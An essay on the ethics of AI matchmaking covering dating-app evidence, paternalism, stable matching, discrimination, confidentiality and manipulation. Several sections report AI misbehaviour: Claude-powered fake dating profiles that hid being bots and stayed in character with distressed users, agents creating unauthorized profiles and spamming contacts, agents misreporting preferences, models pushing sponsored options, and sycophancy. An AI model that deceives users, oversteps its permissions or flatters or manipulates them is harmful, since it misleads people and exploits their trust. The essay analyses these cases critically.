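Other groups of users seem to do fine. In *Depathologizing Queer Adults’ Dating App Use in Canada*, people who used the apps more intensively were more satisfied with life, and no more depressed or anxious. *Dating Application Use and Its Relationship with Mental Health Outcomes* surveyed 442 men in Thailand who have sex with men, and found no significant difference in distress or depression between current users, former users and men who had never used the apps. Among current users, those who were on the apps late at night had about twice the odds of distress. Late-night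 use might cause distress, but distress also keeps people awake. If Nora opens the app at two in the morning, the company has a reason to ask how she is, but it can't conclude that the app is bad for her.

### Are couples who met online happier?

Studies of couples test the apps' results more directly, but their findings conflict. A team led by the psychologist John Cacioppo surveyed 19,131 Americans who had married between 2005 and 2012. The University of Chicago's *Meeting online leads to happier, more enduring marriages* reports that those who met online rated their marriages 5.64 on average, compared with 5.48 for those who met offline. Scientific American's *Meeting Your Spouse Online May Lead to A Better Marriage* gives break-up rates of 5.96% for the online group and 7.67% for the offline group. The dating site eHarmony commissioned the survey and paid Cacioppo as an adviser, but it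 agreed in advance not to influence publication, and independent statisticians oversaw the work.

Twelve years later, Kowal, Sorokowski and colleagues found the reverse in *Meeting partners online is related to lower relationship satisfaction and love*, a study of 6,646 partnered people in 50 countries. Among people whose relationships began in 2010 or later, average satisfaction was 4.20 out of 5 for those who had met online and 4.28 for those who had met offline.

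Kowal and colleagues call the difference small, with a standardised effect size of 0.43, but even that looks too large. The gap is 0.08 points, so an effect of 0.43 would require people's answers to have a standard deviation of about 0.19. Whole-number answers that average 4.28 must have a standard deviation of at least 0.45, so the effect can hardly exceed 0.18.

The two studies may both be right about the people they surveyed. Cacioppo's team looked only at marriages, from a time when online dating mostly meant websites with long profiles. Kowal and colleagues also included unmarried couples, many of whom met after swiping became common. They cite several studies that found no significant difference in satisfaction, including a Swiss one, *The demography of swiping right*.

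Neither study can show that the way couples met made them more or less happy. Both teams acknowledge that people who look for a partner online may differ in personality or in how much they want to marry. Kowal and colleagues also questioned people only once, and their sample did not include couples who had already separated. Their survey put everyone who met online in one group, whether through a dating app or on social media. Cacioppo's team distinguished between online venues. About 45% of those who met online had used a dating site, the University of Chicago reports, and marriages that began in virtual worlds were among the least successful. But the averages above combine all online venues, so we can learn very little from them about whether software matched people well.

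### The argument for overriding a request

Someone might still conclude that a good matchmaker should sometimes ignore what its users ask for. Acting against a person's wishes for their own good is called *paternalism*. The argument for it has five premises.

1. A matchmaker should do what is best for the user.
2. Some requests lead to a worse result for the user than another introduction would.
3. The matchmaker can tell which requests those are and which introduction would be better.
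4. Asking or advising the user would not work as well.
5. The better result is worth more to the user than the control she loses.

If all five are true, the matchmaker should sometimes introduce Tomas although Nora asked for someone like Idris.

People who object on grounds of autonomy mainly dispute the first and last premises. Nora hired a service to carry out a task, and it's her life. A travel agent who thinks a client needs mountain air should still book the beach trip the client asked for. Choosing for herself also teaches Nora what she likes, which she can't learn if someone quietly improves her choices.

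Nora is free to turn Tomas down, but she can't accept Idris if she never hears about him. If she had told the matchmaker in advance to ignore her list once a month and surprise her, sending Tomas would follow her instructions and the objection would no longer apply.

The second premise is almost certainly true of some people, but the evidence doesn't show how common this is. A person's list of preferences may be a poor predictor of whom they will like and still do them no harm.

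The third premise is the weakest. Questionnaires could not predict which strangers would like each other, and nobody has shown that AI interviews can. The software isn't a better guide to whom Nora will like just because her own list is a poor one. Nora also has information the software lacks, such as why she minds about smoking. And when she is wrong about herself, she suffers most of the harm, while a company with a mistaken theory of love can apply it to a million users at once.

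The fourth premise often fails too, because asking takes a single message. A matchmaker can also do a lot for a user's wellbeing without overriding their requests. If two men met all five of Nora's requests, it could introduce her to the one more likely to suit her.

A company could abuse this argument even if every premise were true. On the earlier figures, introducing Nora to Ben instead of Idris would earn about $55 more in subscription fees, while introducing her to Tomas instead would lose about $7. The company could explain either choice by saying that Nora's list was not good for her. Revenue from Ben would arrive within months, but nobody would know for a year or more whether the explanation was true. The staff might sincerely believe it, since people easily believe a theory of wellbeing that makes their company money. An override is therefore more credible when it costs the company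 money.

A matchmaker that doubts a request has four main options.

| Response | What the matchmaker does for Nora | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Obey | Introduces Idris | She may miss someone better |
| Ask | Checks which of her five conditions she would give up for the right man | She has to answer another question |
| Advise | Offers Idris, explains why Tomas might suit her and lets her choose | She may trust poor advice |
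| Silently correct | Introduces Tomas and never mentions Idris | She can't spot or fix a mistake |

Advice can also become pressure, especially when it comes from an AI voice that someone has talked to about their past relationships for half an hour.

### A very narrow list

A user might set five conditions for a partner in a city where 20,000 suitable singles use the service. If three in ten people meet each condition and the conditions are unrelated, about 49 people meet all five. If one in twenty of those would accept the user, the user has two or three possible matches. Dropping one condition would raise the number to about eight.

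The user doesn't know how many people each condition excludes. The matchmaker can tell them without any theory of what is good for them. It can then ask which conditions are essential, since a form with five boxes to tick doesn't separate those from the rest. Devenport and colleagues describe research suggesting that people treat some traits as necessities, with a minimum that a partner must reach, and others as luxuries.

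Some of the conditions people set for a partner deserve more doubt than others. UC Davis reports on a study of 4,500 blind dates that the matchmaking company Tawkify set up for people seeking a long-term partner. Most had named an upper age limit, but it had no bearing on their actual choices. The study did not follow couples past the first date, though, and someone who enjoys an evening with an older partner may still have a sound reason for the limit. A condition about wanting children is less open to doubt, because it matters just as much however well the first date goes.

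So the best response here is to advise and ask, then obey. If the user hears the numbers and keeps all five conditions, the matchmaker should respect them and say that the wait may be long. Silent correction would take an evening from two people and might end as soon as the user noticed the broken condition. (Lists that exclude whole groups of people also raise the question of what the matchmaker owes to those it leaves out.)

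### Partners who treat the user badly

Suppose a user's last three partners were controlling, and the user keeps accepting introductions to people who seem similar. Software that learns only from acceptances would keep suggesting such people. Following the user's revealed preferences is clearly wrong here, and all three accounts of wellbeing support that conclusion.

Part of the solution isn't paternalistic. If several users credibly report that a candidate threatened them, the company should stop introducing that person to anyone. Users never asked to meet people who make threats. They may have asked for someone confident or intense, with no way of knowing that the person they met would also be threatening.

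It is harder to decide how to treat candidates whom nobody has reported but who resemble the user's former partners. Software that can't predict who will get on may be no better at predicting who will become controlling, and a false alarm would be unfair to the candidate. The user's history of similar partners may also have come from the matchmaker's own recommendations.

The matchmaker could instead ask what the user would like to change. It has to ask tactfully, because telling someone "you keep choosing bad partners" blames them for what other people did. If the user agrees that there is a pattern, they could set a rule in advance to restrain their impulses, such as waiting a day before accepting anyone who wants to meet the same night. If the matchmaker silently corrected for the pattern, it might protect the user on the app, but they would learn nothing that could help with someone they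 met at a party.

### Casual dating and predicted regret

Another user asks for casual dates, and the software predicts that the user will regret them. The accounts of wellbeing can differ on whether the dates would be good for this user. If the user has thought about it and wants casual dating, a desire-based account supports the request. On a pleasure-based account, the answer depends on how the user would feel during and after the dates. An objective list that includes committed love might count against the request even if the user enjoyed every date.

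The prediction is likely to be wrong about many people. Suppose 20 of every 100 users who ask for casual dating will regret it, and the software flags 70% of them but also 30% of the other 80. It therefore flags 38 people, 24 of whom would have had no regrets.

Regret is also a poor measure of wellbeing. Someone can regret one evening and still be glad of the year as a whole. They might have regretted a serious relationship more, so the software would have to compare predicted regret under both options. A wish for casual dating is not necessarily impulsive, either. Someone may choose it deliberately after a divorce or before a move abroad.

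The matchmaker should therefore do as this user asks. If the user has said after several casual dates that they felt worse, the matchmaker could mention this once and ask whether they still want casual dates. Silently introducing the user to people who want a lasting relationship would be the worst option, because those people would agree to the date believing that the user wanted the same.

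## What does a matchmaker owe the person it introduces?

Every choice a matchmaker makes for Nora is also a choice for Tomas or Idris, and what suits her may not suit them.

### When first choices conflict

Suppose a service has only four users, and each of them ranks the two people they could meet.

| | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| Nora | Idris | Tomas |
| Lena | Tomas | Idris |
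| Idris | Lena | Nora |
| Tomas | Nora | Lena |

There are only two ways to pair Nora and Lena with Idris and Tomas. If Nora meets Idris and Lena meets Tomas, both women get their first choice and both men get their second. The other pairing gives the men their first choice and the women their second.

Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, call an arrangement *stable* if nobody would rather be single than keep their partner, and no two people prefer each other to their own partners. Both arrangements are stable, so the matchmaker can't use stability to choose between them.

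The Gale–Shapley algorithm, also called *deferred acceptance*, always finds a stable arrangement. Everyone on one side proposes to their favourite. Those who receive proposals hold on to the best one and reject the rest, and anyone rejected proposes to the next person on their list. This continues until nobody has a proposal left to make. If the women propose, Nora asks Idris and Lena asks Tomas. Neither man gets another offer, so the women get their first choices. If the men propose, the men get their first choices instead. In larger markets too, the algorithm gives the proposing side its best stable arrangement and the other side its worst.

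Few dating services pair everyone off at once like this. But a matchmaker that starts from one side's favourites, and asks the other side only for a yes or no, may favour the first side in a similar way. With four users, the matchmaker could toss a coin to choose between the two arrangements, which would give everyone the same chance of getting their first choice.

The software could also ask how strongly each person feels, but people might exaggerate. People can gain by lying even when they only rank their choices. Suppose the women propose, and Tomas falsely tells the software that he would rather stay single than meet Lena. He turns her down, so she proposes to Idris. Idris prefers her to Nora and drops Nora, who then proposes to Tomas. Both men now have their first choice, and the two honest women have their second. Hoshino and colleagues cite the economist Alvin Roth's proof that no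 procedure can always produce a stable arrangement and also make honesty the best strategy for everyone.

### Crowding and limits on choice

When hundreds of users write to Alex, most never get a reply. A matchmaker can reduce this crowding by showing everyone fewer people.

*Competing by Restricting Choice* (Halaburda, Piskorski and Yildirim, 2014) explains why users might even pay more to meet fewer candidates. In its model, everyone meets the same number of randomly chosen people and can make an offer to at most one of them. Two people match if they choose each other. Tastes are unrelated, so nobody is more popular than anybody else. When everyone meets more candidates, each person will probably like their favourite more, but that favourite has also met more people and is less likely to choose them in return.

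For example, suppose how much a person likes each candidate is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 100, and so is the value they put on staying single. If everyone meets *N* people, the chance that someone's favourite chooses them is 1/(*N* + 1). The last three columns show how much a person gains on average over staying single.

| People each user meets | Chance that the favourite agrees | Gain if being single is worth 0 | Gain if it is worth 50 | Gain if it is worth 80 |
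|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25.0 | 6.3 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 33% | 22.2 | 6.9 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 20% | 16.0 | 6.1 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 9% | 8.3 | 3.7 | 1.1 |

A person who hates being single does best by meeting one candidate, while someone who is almost as happy alone does best by meeting about four. Halaburda and colleagues use this difference to explain why eHarmony could limit its members to seven new candidates and still charge over 25% more than Match.com, which let people browse thousands.

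The service in this model chooses candidates at random, so users can benefit from a short list even if the software can't predict well who will get on. But the limit has to apply to both sides. If Nora sees one man a week and he sees fifty women, she has less choice and still competes with forty-nine others.

In *Designing Approximately Optimal Search on Matching Platforms*, Immorlica, Lucier and colleagues (2021) model a platform that decides how often each type of person meets each other type. People learn how well they suit each other only when they meet, and then accept or keep looking. Some leave the platform before they find anyone. Finding the best set of meeting rates is computationally intractable, but they construct a simple set that always achieves at least a quarter of the greatest possible total benefit. It splits the platform into separate groups, and in each group everyone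 on one side is of the same type. It did substantially better than this minimum in their simulations.

Researchers have found that a platform sometimes does more good overall by restricting whom people can meet. Without a restriction, people who might still meet someone they would like more have a reason to turn down everyone else, including those who would have been happy with them.

The guarantee covers only the total, so some users could do badly. The model also assumes that both people in a couple value the match equally, which rules out the conflict between Nora and Idris. If a service keeps Alex from most users for the general good, it needs a fair way to decide who gets the introduction. It could sell access, as Hinge does with roses, or favour people who might otherwise leave, as software that maximises retention would. A lottery among users whom Alex would plausibly accept seems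 fairer than either. Whatever the method, users should know that the service rations introductions, or they may assume they are seeing the best candidates for them.

### Showing users who already likes them

Many messages go to people who don't want them because the sender can't tell who does. *Search Frictions and Sorting in Two-Sided Markets* (Yoo, Yao and colleagues, 2025) analyses an experiment in which a dating platform gave some users this information. In 2016 the platform picked 100,000 people who had recently joined. For 30 days, half of them could see at once, without paying the usual fee, whether the person in a profile had already liked them. The others found out only if they liked the person first.

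The analysis covers 15,805 of these users, all heterosexual, who viewed profiles one at a time on the mobile app. It counts a match when the user starts a conversation and each person sends at least two messages.

| Per 100 users | Without the information | With the information |
|---|---|---|
| Men's matches with women who had liked them | 25 | 28 |
| Women's matches with men who had liked them | 32 | 41 |
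| Men's matches with other women | 68 | 72 |
| Women's matches with other men | 22 | 23 |

Only the increases in the first two rows are statistically significant. Those extra matches were with candidates who had already shown interest, so the candidates probably gained too. Men with the information also sent 15% fewer likes to women who hadn't liked them, which may have spared some women unwanted attention.

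Candidates lose some privacy, though. Normally, Nora learns that Idris likes her only if she likes him back. With the new feature she finds out either way, and he may not want her to know. A matchmaker can avoid this by revealing interest and introducing people only after both have said yes.

Yoo and colleagues also simulated a market of 11,807 men and 3,998 women, using preferences they had estimated from people's behaviour. Showing proposers who had liked them helped mainly the proposers. When men proposed, their benefit after subtracting the burden of searching rose by 54%, while women's rose by an insignificant 0.2%. When women proposed, women gained 77% and men 0.3%. Part of the proposers' gain comes from the model's assumption that liking someone is stressful unless the user already knows the interest is mutual.

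Who proposed also mattered when Yoo and colleagues removed all search costs in their simulation. The average woman's partner moved up 97 places on her list of 11,807 men if men proposed, and 1,145 places if women did. Each figure has a different starting point, so the gap between them doesn't show exactly how much women lose when men propose.

### Requests that exclude a group

Some users ask not to meet people of a particular race, or anyone with a disability. There is a strong case for honouring such requests, because nobody owes anyone a date. If the matchmaker ignored the request, the candidate would also waste an evening and perhaps $15 on somebody who had asked not to meet people like them. Some of these requests come from people who face prejudice themselves. A Black woman may want a partner who knows what racism is like, and a deaf man may want one who signs.

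On the other hand, if thousands of users make the same request, they can shut a candidate out of a service that the candidate pays for, even if each refusal means little to the user who makes it. Many such requests probably rest on stereotypes that the user would drop after getting to know someone. And a company that offers a list of races to exclude makes excluding people by race look like a normal way to choose a partner.

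A matchmaker can honour a request without amplifying it, which happens when software applies some users' prejudice to everyone. Suppose users normally accept 30% of the candidates they see. When the candidates are from a certain minority, 10% of users accept none, 30% accept 20% of them, and the other 60% still accept 30%. The average acceptance rate for minority candidates is then 24%.

Software that ranks otherwise similar people by these averages will put every majority candidate ahead of every minority one. If each user sees ten people a day and the city has plenty of majority candidates, no user sees a minority candidate, not even the 60% who have no preference. The software also collects no new data that could change its ranking.

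People's past behaviour may also make them look more prejudiced than they are, because they avoid candidates they expect to reject them. In the experiment by Yoo and colleagues, knowing who had liked them made users more willing to write to people they seemed unlikely to match with. Software that learns only from who writes to whom would treat this fear of rejection as a lack of interest.

The evidence on race itself is weak. Among matches with people who had already liked the user, 61% were between people of different races when users had the information and 57% when they didn't, a difference that is only just statistically significant. Random pairing of the experiment's users would also have produced about 57%, so users without the information showed little sign of choosing their own race. In the simulation, removing the effort of searching raised the share of mixed-race couples from 43%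 to 58% when men proposed, but lowered it from 63% to 55% when women did.

If a user refuses to meet people from a particular group, such as a race, a matchmaker should apply that refusal only to that user's introductions. It shouldn't suggest such refusals, guess them from behaviour or rank people by how popular their group is. Deleting race from the data won't be enough, because photos and names reveal much of the same information. The company has to check how often people from each group appear in other users' introductions. Minority candidates will then be turned down more often as well as matched more often, but if the user decides first, the candidate need never hear about being turned down.

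A user who asks not to meet disabled people can sometimes make a more precise request instead. Someone who wants a climbing partner can ask for a climber, which includes disabled climbers and leaves out anyone who would hate climbing. Candidates should also decide for themselves when to mention a disability. If someone tells an AI interviewer that they have epilepsy and the software then stops introducing them to other users, they lose those introductions because they were honest.

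### Messages the sender did not write

Candidates decide whether to meet someone partly based on that person's messages. Scientific American's *So You Fell for a Robot* describes apps such as Rizz and YourMove AI, which suggest replies when a user uploads a screenshot of a conversation. In a survey by Match and researchers at the Kinsey Institute, 26% of single Americans said they used AI to improve their dating, more than four times the share a year earlier. Many people report matches who were engaging by text but boring in person. No study has shown whether AI-written messages lead to more dates.

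Some of this help is harmless. If Tomas has dyslexia and uses AI to correct his spelling, Nora loses nothing. But if the AI writes his jokes, she may agree to meet him for a sense of humour he doesn't have. A friend could also write his jokes, but is unlikely to do it for messages to forty women at once. A matchmaker can't detect every outside tool, but it can tell candidates what help its own software gives.

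In an extreme case, the sender was not a real person. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a network of fake dating apps that used the company's Claude models. A studio in China ran more than 20 versions for American users, according to CNA's *‘They did actually feel real’* (2026). The apps claimed all their users were real, but about three in four profiles were AI characters. 凤凰网's *Anthropic披露AI相亲骗局* (2026) reports that in two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 of these characters sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people, an average of up to 94 messages per person. Users had to pay to keep chatting.

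The operators told Claude never to admit to being a bot. They also paid real people to appear when a user asked for a video call. For every message, these workers only had to pick one of three AI-written replies. An app could truthfully say that "a real person sent this message" and still mislead the reader, so candidates need to know who wrote a message as well as who sent it.

In a few of the conversations Anthropic checked, users said they were seriously ill or in great distress. Claude noted the possible harm in its internal reasoning but continued the conversation in character.

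### Agents that date on someone's behalf

Software can also run the whole conversation openly. Volar, an app that launched in late 2023 and closed in 2024, let people train AI versions of themselves to flirt with each other before the people met.

In early 2026, AI agents began looking for dates for people who hadn't asked them to. The Star's *Hot bots* (2026) describes Jack Luo, a 21-year-old student in California who used OpenClaw, an AI assistant that can carry out tasks online. He told it to join Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and other platforms. It also created a profile for him on MoltMatch, a dating site, and started screening potential dates. Luo was looking for love, but he said the profile "doesn't really show who I actually am".

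Luo had at least chosen to use the assistant. June Chong, a model in Malaysia, had no AI agent and didn't use dating apps, but her photos appeared on one of MoltMatch's most popular profiles, under the name June Wu. The OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Creates Unauthorized Dating Profiles, Raising Privacy Concerns* (2026) attributes this to the AI. Andy Chun, a professor at Hong Kong Polytechnic University, told AFP that a person had probably linked an agent to a fake X account containing her photos. In either case, a dating site would be harder to misuse like this if it checked whether the people in its photos had agreed to appear.

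An agent with access to someone's messages can also bother people who never joined a dating service. Chris Boyd, a software engineer, gave the AI agent OpenClaw access to his iMessage account. It sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and spammed other contacts at random, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026).

So permission to use an assistant should not count as permission to date through it, and nobody can give that permission for someone else. The table sets out one reasonable standard for what candidates need to know and agree to, which depends on how much the software does.

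| What the software does | What the candidate should know | What the candidate should agree to |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects a user's spelling | Nothing | Nothing |
| Suggests messages for a user to send | That the service offers this | Nothing |
| Writes and sends messages for a user | That software is writing, before they reply | Talking to software |
| Questions candidates for a user | Who will see the answers, and for how long | The questions, and any later use of the answers |
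| Speaks as the candidate, including on simulated dates | What it says in their name | Having a stand-in at all |

The last row matters even if no other person reads the conversation. If Tomas's simulated double says something he never would, he could lose a real introduction and never find out why.

If many people used agents, the agents could either negotiate with each other or send their users' preferences to a central matchmaker. Hoshino and colleagues compared the two approaches in simulated markets for jobs, schools and nurseries, but not dating. Each market had five agents on both sides and used language models released in 2025.

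Deferred acceptance produced a stable result in at least 86% of trials in every setting. When the software paired agents at random to talk, they never reached a stable result in more than 60% of trials. Agents that could choose whom to approach did better, and in a few settings they almost always reached a stable result, but they usually did worse than deferred acceptance. So two people whose agents negotiate freely may not be matched even though each is the other's best option.

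A central matchmaker works only if agents tell it the truth. Under deferred acceptance, agents gave their true preferences 95% of the time in two settings where human participants had done so about 55% of the time. But these agents were on the proposing side, which can't gain by lying. The study didn't let the accepting side submit false preferences, so it didn't test the kind of lie that worked for Tomas. Under another procedure, in which lying can help, agents often lied and tended to get better results when they did. An agent told to find Nora the best possible partner might therefore misrepresent what she wants without asking her, and put other users at a disadvantage.

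The agents in this study also knew everyone's preferences from the start. In dating, most people don't know their own that well.

### Can one matchmaker represent both people?

One system can do a lot for two people at once without taking sides. It can ask Nora and Tomas separately whether they would like to meet, and share their answers only if both say yes. It can also find an evening when both are free and a restaurant they both like.

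The interests of two people being introduced diverge when one of them has something to hide. Suppose Nora has told the AI interviewer that she will probably move to Lisbon in the spring, and Tomas has told it that he wants someone who will stay. The matchmaker would betray Nora's confidence if it told Tomas about the move, but it would mislead him if it sent a cheerful summary of their compatibility that left the move out.

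The matchmaker could ask Nora whether she would like to mention Lisbon before Tomas decides. If she refuses, it can introduce her to someone else without giving Tomas a reason. In general, it can use private information to avoid an introduction that one person would clearly refuse if they knew the facts. It shouldn't recommend an introduction to someone while withholding a fact that makes the recommendation false. It can leave minor facts, such as Nora's snoring, for Tomas to learn from her.

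However, a matchmaker can't advocate for both people. If Tomas hesitates, Nora's advocate would try to persuade him, while his own would help him work out whether he wants to go. Giving each user a separate agent doesn't solve this if the same company runs both and trains them to increase the number of dates, because both will push their users to say yes. Each agent would need to act only for its own user and keep that user's secrets from the other agent. Otherwise, the company should present its software as a go-between and not as anyone's personal representative.

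### When safety comes before confidentiality

A matchmaker should keep most of the secrets that people tell its AI interviewer, including past illnesses, old heartbreaks and their feelings about their mother. A serious threat to someone's safety is different, but the matchmaker can often deal with it without revealing anything. For example, if a user says they want to hurt the next person they meet, the company should stop introducing that user to anyone.

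That isn't enough once people are in contact. Suppose a woman reports that a man assaulted her on Tuesday, and he has a date with Lena on Thursday. If the company only suspends his account, Lena may still go on the date. The company should tell her that it has cancelled the date because of a safety concern and advise her not to meet him. She doesn't need to know who reported him or exactly what happened.

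Even a short warning could put the woman who reported him at risk. If he has been on only one date that month, he will know who complained. If there is time, the company should ask her what she is worried about and tell her before it acts. If she asks it to do nothing, it should still warn Lena, who is in danger and can't protect herself if she doesn't know about it.

The company also owes something to the man, who may be innocent. A credible report should be enough to cancel one date, since losing it does him little harm. A permanent ban would harm him much more, so the company should have a person look at the evidence and hear his side before imposing one.

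A conviction is stronger evidence than a report. South Australia plans to ban sex offenders from dating apps, which would be a first for the country, according to Fullerton. But such a ban can't cover people who haven't been convicted.

Voice interviews will produce many warnings that are less certain. When the AI asks Lena about her past relationships, she might describe a former boyfriend who read her messages and wouldn't let her see her friends. The software might match the details to Idris, who is due to meet Nora on Friday. But Lena may not have meant to report anyone, and the software may have identified the wrong man. The matchmaker should ask Lena whether she wants to make a report and explain what would happen if she did. It shouldn't tell Nora what Lena said unless Lena describes a serious danger.

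## When does guidance become manipulation?

A matchmaker that leaves the decision to Nora can still influence what she decides. She may welcome some of that influence, such as hearing why Tomas could suit her. *Manipulation* is influence that bypasses a person's judgment or exploits its weaknesses instead of informing it. The table compares it with other ways of getting Nora to meet someone.

| Kind of influence | What the matchmaker does | Example |
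|---|---|---|
| Information | States facts | Ben lives four miles away |
| Advice | Recommends what would serve her aims | She wants children, so she should meet Tomas first |
| Persuasion | Gives reasons for changing her mind | Height made no difference to how she rated her last six dates |
| Manipulation | Works on a weak spot in her judgment | If she turns Ben down, she may end up alone like her aunt |
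| Coercion | Leaves her no acceptable alternative | She must meet Ben or lose her account |

Nora can check the reasons behind advice or persuasion and reject them. Coercion takes away her alternatives, whereas manipulation leaves them in place but interferes with how she chooses between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) takes this contrast from the philosopher Joseph Raz.

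### Where the accounts disagree

Suppose Nora told the AI interviewer that she is afraid of ending up like her aunt, who lived alone and hated it. Weeks later she hesitates over Ben, and the matchmaker reminds her of her aunt and of how long it has been since her last date. Everything it tells her is true, and she can see what it is doing.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as influence that a person isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of, so by their definition the reminder isn't manipulation. Joel Rudinow counts deception and playing on a supposed weakness as manipulation, so by his the reminder probably qualifies. Other philosophers think manipulation bypasses reason. If that means producing behaviour without any deliberation, the reminder doesn't qualify, because Nora still thinks it over. If it means any influence that isn't rational,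 the reminder qualifies, but so does dressing well for a date.

The hidden-influence account does not easily cover nagging and guilt trips, which most people call manipulative even though they are obvious. Rudinow's account needs a way to distinguish a weakness from an ordinary feeling. Nora's fear of being alone is a good reason to go on dates, but not to meet Ben instead of waiting for Idris. The reminder is manipulative because the matchmaker uses her fear as a reason to choose Ben, and secrecy would only make it harder to resist.

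Manipulation can be wrong even when it turns out well. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) separate *process harm*, which comes from undermining someone's reasoning, from *outcome harm*, which comes from what the person then does. If the matchmaker had frightened Nora into meeting Tomas and they had married happily, it would have caused process harm but no outcome harm.

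Some philosophers think manipulation requires intentions, which software may not have. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Klenk's account requires only carelessness about whether an influence shows people real reasons. This account fits matchmakers well, because one trained to increase accepted dates may learn to bring up frightening relatives without anyone planning it. The company is still responsible if it never checked how its software was getting people to agree.

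### What a conversation adds

A ranked feed can influence Nora by putting Ben first, but she sees his own photos and words and can scroll past him. A conversational matchmaker writes the description of Ben itself. Nora has also told it about her aunt, and she is inclined to trust it because she has talked to it for half an hour, which may be longer than anyone else has listened to her that week.

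A matchmaker can also use the same conversation to sell. Known earns its $15 only when people agree to a date, so it has most to gain from pushing users when they are in doubt. A matchmaker with a premium tier could mention the upgrade just after a user has described a bad break-up. Outsiders would find this hard to detect, because each user has a different conversation.

### How far words can steer a choice

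No published experiment has tested whether a chatbot can persuade people to go on dates. In the closest experiment, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, 2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book that they expected to receive. The researchers had randomly chosen a fifth of the books to be "sponsored" and promoted them in different ways.

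| How the service promoted sponsored books | People who chose one | Accuracy at spotting them |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed them first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

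The last column shows what share of the books people named as promoted were actually promoted. Anyone who noticed no promotion scored zero.

Switching from a search engine to a chatbot made little difference, but instructions to persuade changed the choice of about a third of the participants. The labels lowered that share, though the drop could easily be due to chance.

The chatbots rarely told outright lies. On average they wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others, to which they added warnings and caveats. People chose sponsored books most often in conversations where the chatbot hedged about the alternatives or described them flatly. A matchmaker could do the same to Idris without lying, by writing a warm paragraph about Ben's sense of humour and then mentioning that Idris has a degree and climbs, though he works long hours. Idris would lose the introduction without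 ever seeing how he had been described.

The effect would probably be smaller in dating, because a date takes an evening and people are likely to think harder about it than about a book. Nora will also find out what Ben is like when she meets him, so a good description may get her to a first date but not a second. A company that charges per date still earns money from the first.

Asking users whether they are happy with their choice may not reveal the problem. In one experiment, participants could swap their chosen book for a dollar, and those a chatbot had persuaded kept the book about as often as everyone else. After they learned about the sponsorship, the share who kept it was about five percentage points lower.

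The chatbots in that study were told to persuade, but *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave 23 language models only a mild instruction to favour certain airlines, and then had travellers ask them for a flight. The sponsored flight cost nearly twice as much as the alternative, yet 18 of the 23 models recommended it more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so 83% of the time and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%. On average, the models recommended it to 64% of travellers who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor.

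In matchmaking, the sponsor could be a candidate who pays for prominence, or the company itself if it would rather Nora met Ben. The models Wu and colleagues tested are about a year old or more, and newer ones may behave differently. Still, the result shows that a company can't assume its model will act in the user's interest when one line of its instructions favors someone else. A matchmaker doing this would also be harder to catch than a travel agent. Anyone can see that the expensive flight is the worse deal, but it's harder to show that Ben is a worse match for Nora than Idris.

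Users have at least one defence, which is to ask for a neutral comparison table before the recommendation. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) reports that when people did this, sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% on average across ten open-weight models. Nora could ask for the same facts about each of her three candidates, but this wouldn't help a user of Known, who hears about one person at a time.

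Other research suggests that language models are persuasive but not irresistible. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 121 randomised trials that found AI about as persuasive as people, and a later one of eight studies that found no significant difference between the two. Akbulut and colleagues cite more recent experiments in which models were more persuasive than people who had a financial incentive to persuade. Even if a matchmaker is only as persuasive as a good salesman, it can talk to every user at once.

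It is unclear how much Nora's confessions would help the matchmaker persuade her. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) finds that tailoring arguments to the listener adds little, and that persuasive models succeed mostly by making many factual claims. A matchmaker has few facts about Ben to offer. But what Nora says about her aunt is probably more relevant to her choice of partner than a voter's age is to tax policy. In the book experiment, conversations with more personal appeals did end in more sponsored choices.

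Counting manipulative phrases isn't enough to identify manipulation either. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, in which Gemini 3 Pro tried to change their views on policy, investments or food supplements. In the policy experiments, 30.3% of its replies contained manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency, when the researchers told it to use them, compared with 8.8% when they didn't. Yet it changed people's minds about equally often in both cases. Results also differed between topics and countries, so figures for books or policies are a poor guide to how many people a matchmaker could sway.

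### Flattery

*Sycophancy* is the tendency of language models to tell users they are right. An AI matchmaker has many chances to do this, especially if it asks how each date went.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. When the forum had decided that the poster behaved badly, the models still took the poster's side 51% of the time.

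In one experiment, 800 people talked to a chatbot about a real quarrel of their own. Those whose chatbot flattered them afterwards rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. In another experiment, flattery had the same effect whether participants thought the reply came from a person or an AI, so telling users they are talking to software is unlikely to protect them. People also trusted the flattering chatbots more and were keener to use them again.

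Much the same applies to conversations about dates that went badly. If Nora spent an evening interrupting Idris and the matchmaker assures her that he was a poor listener, she learns nothing and he gets the blame. If the software also uses her account to judge him, it may give him worse introductions in future.

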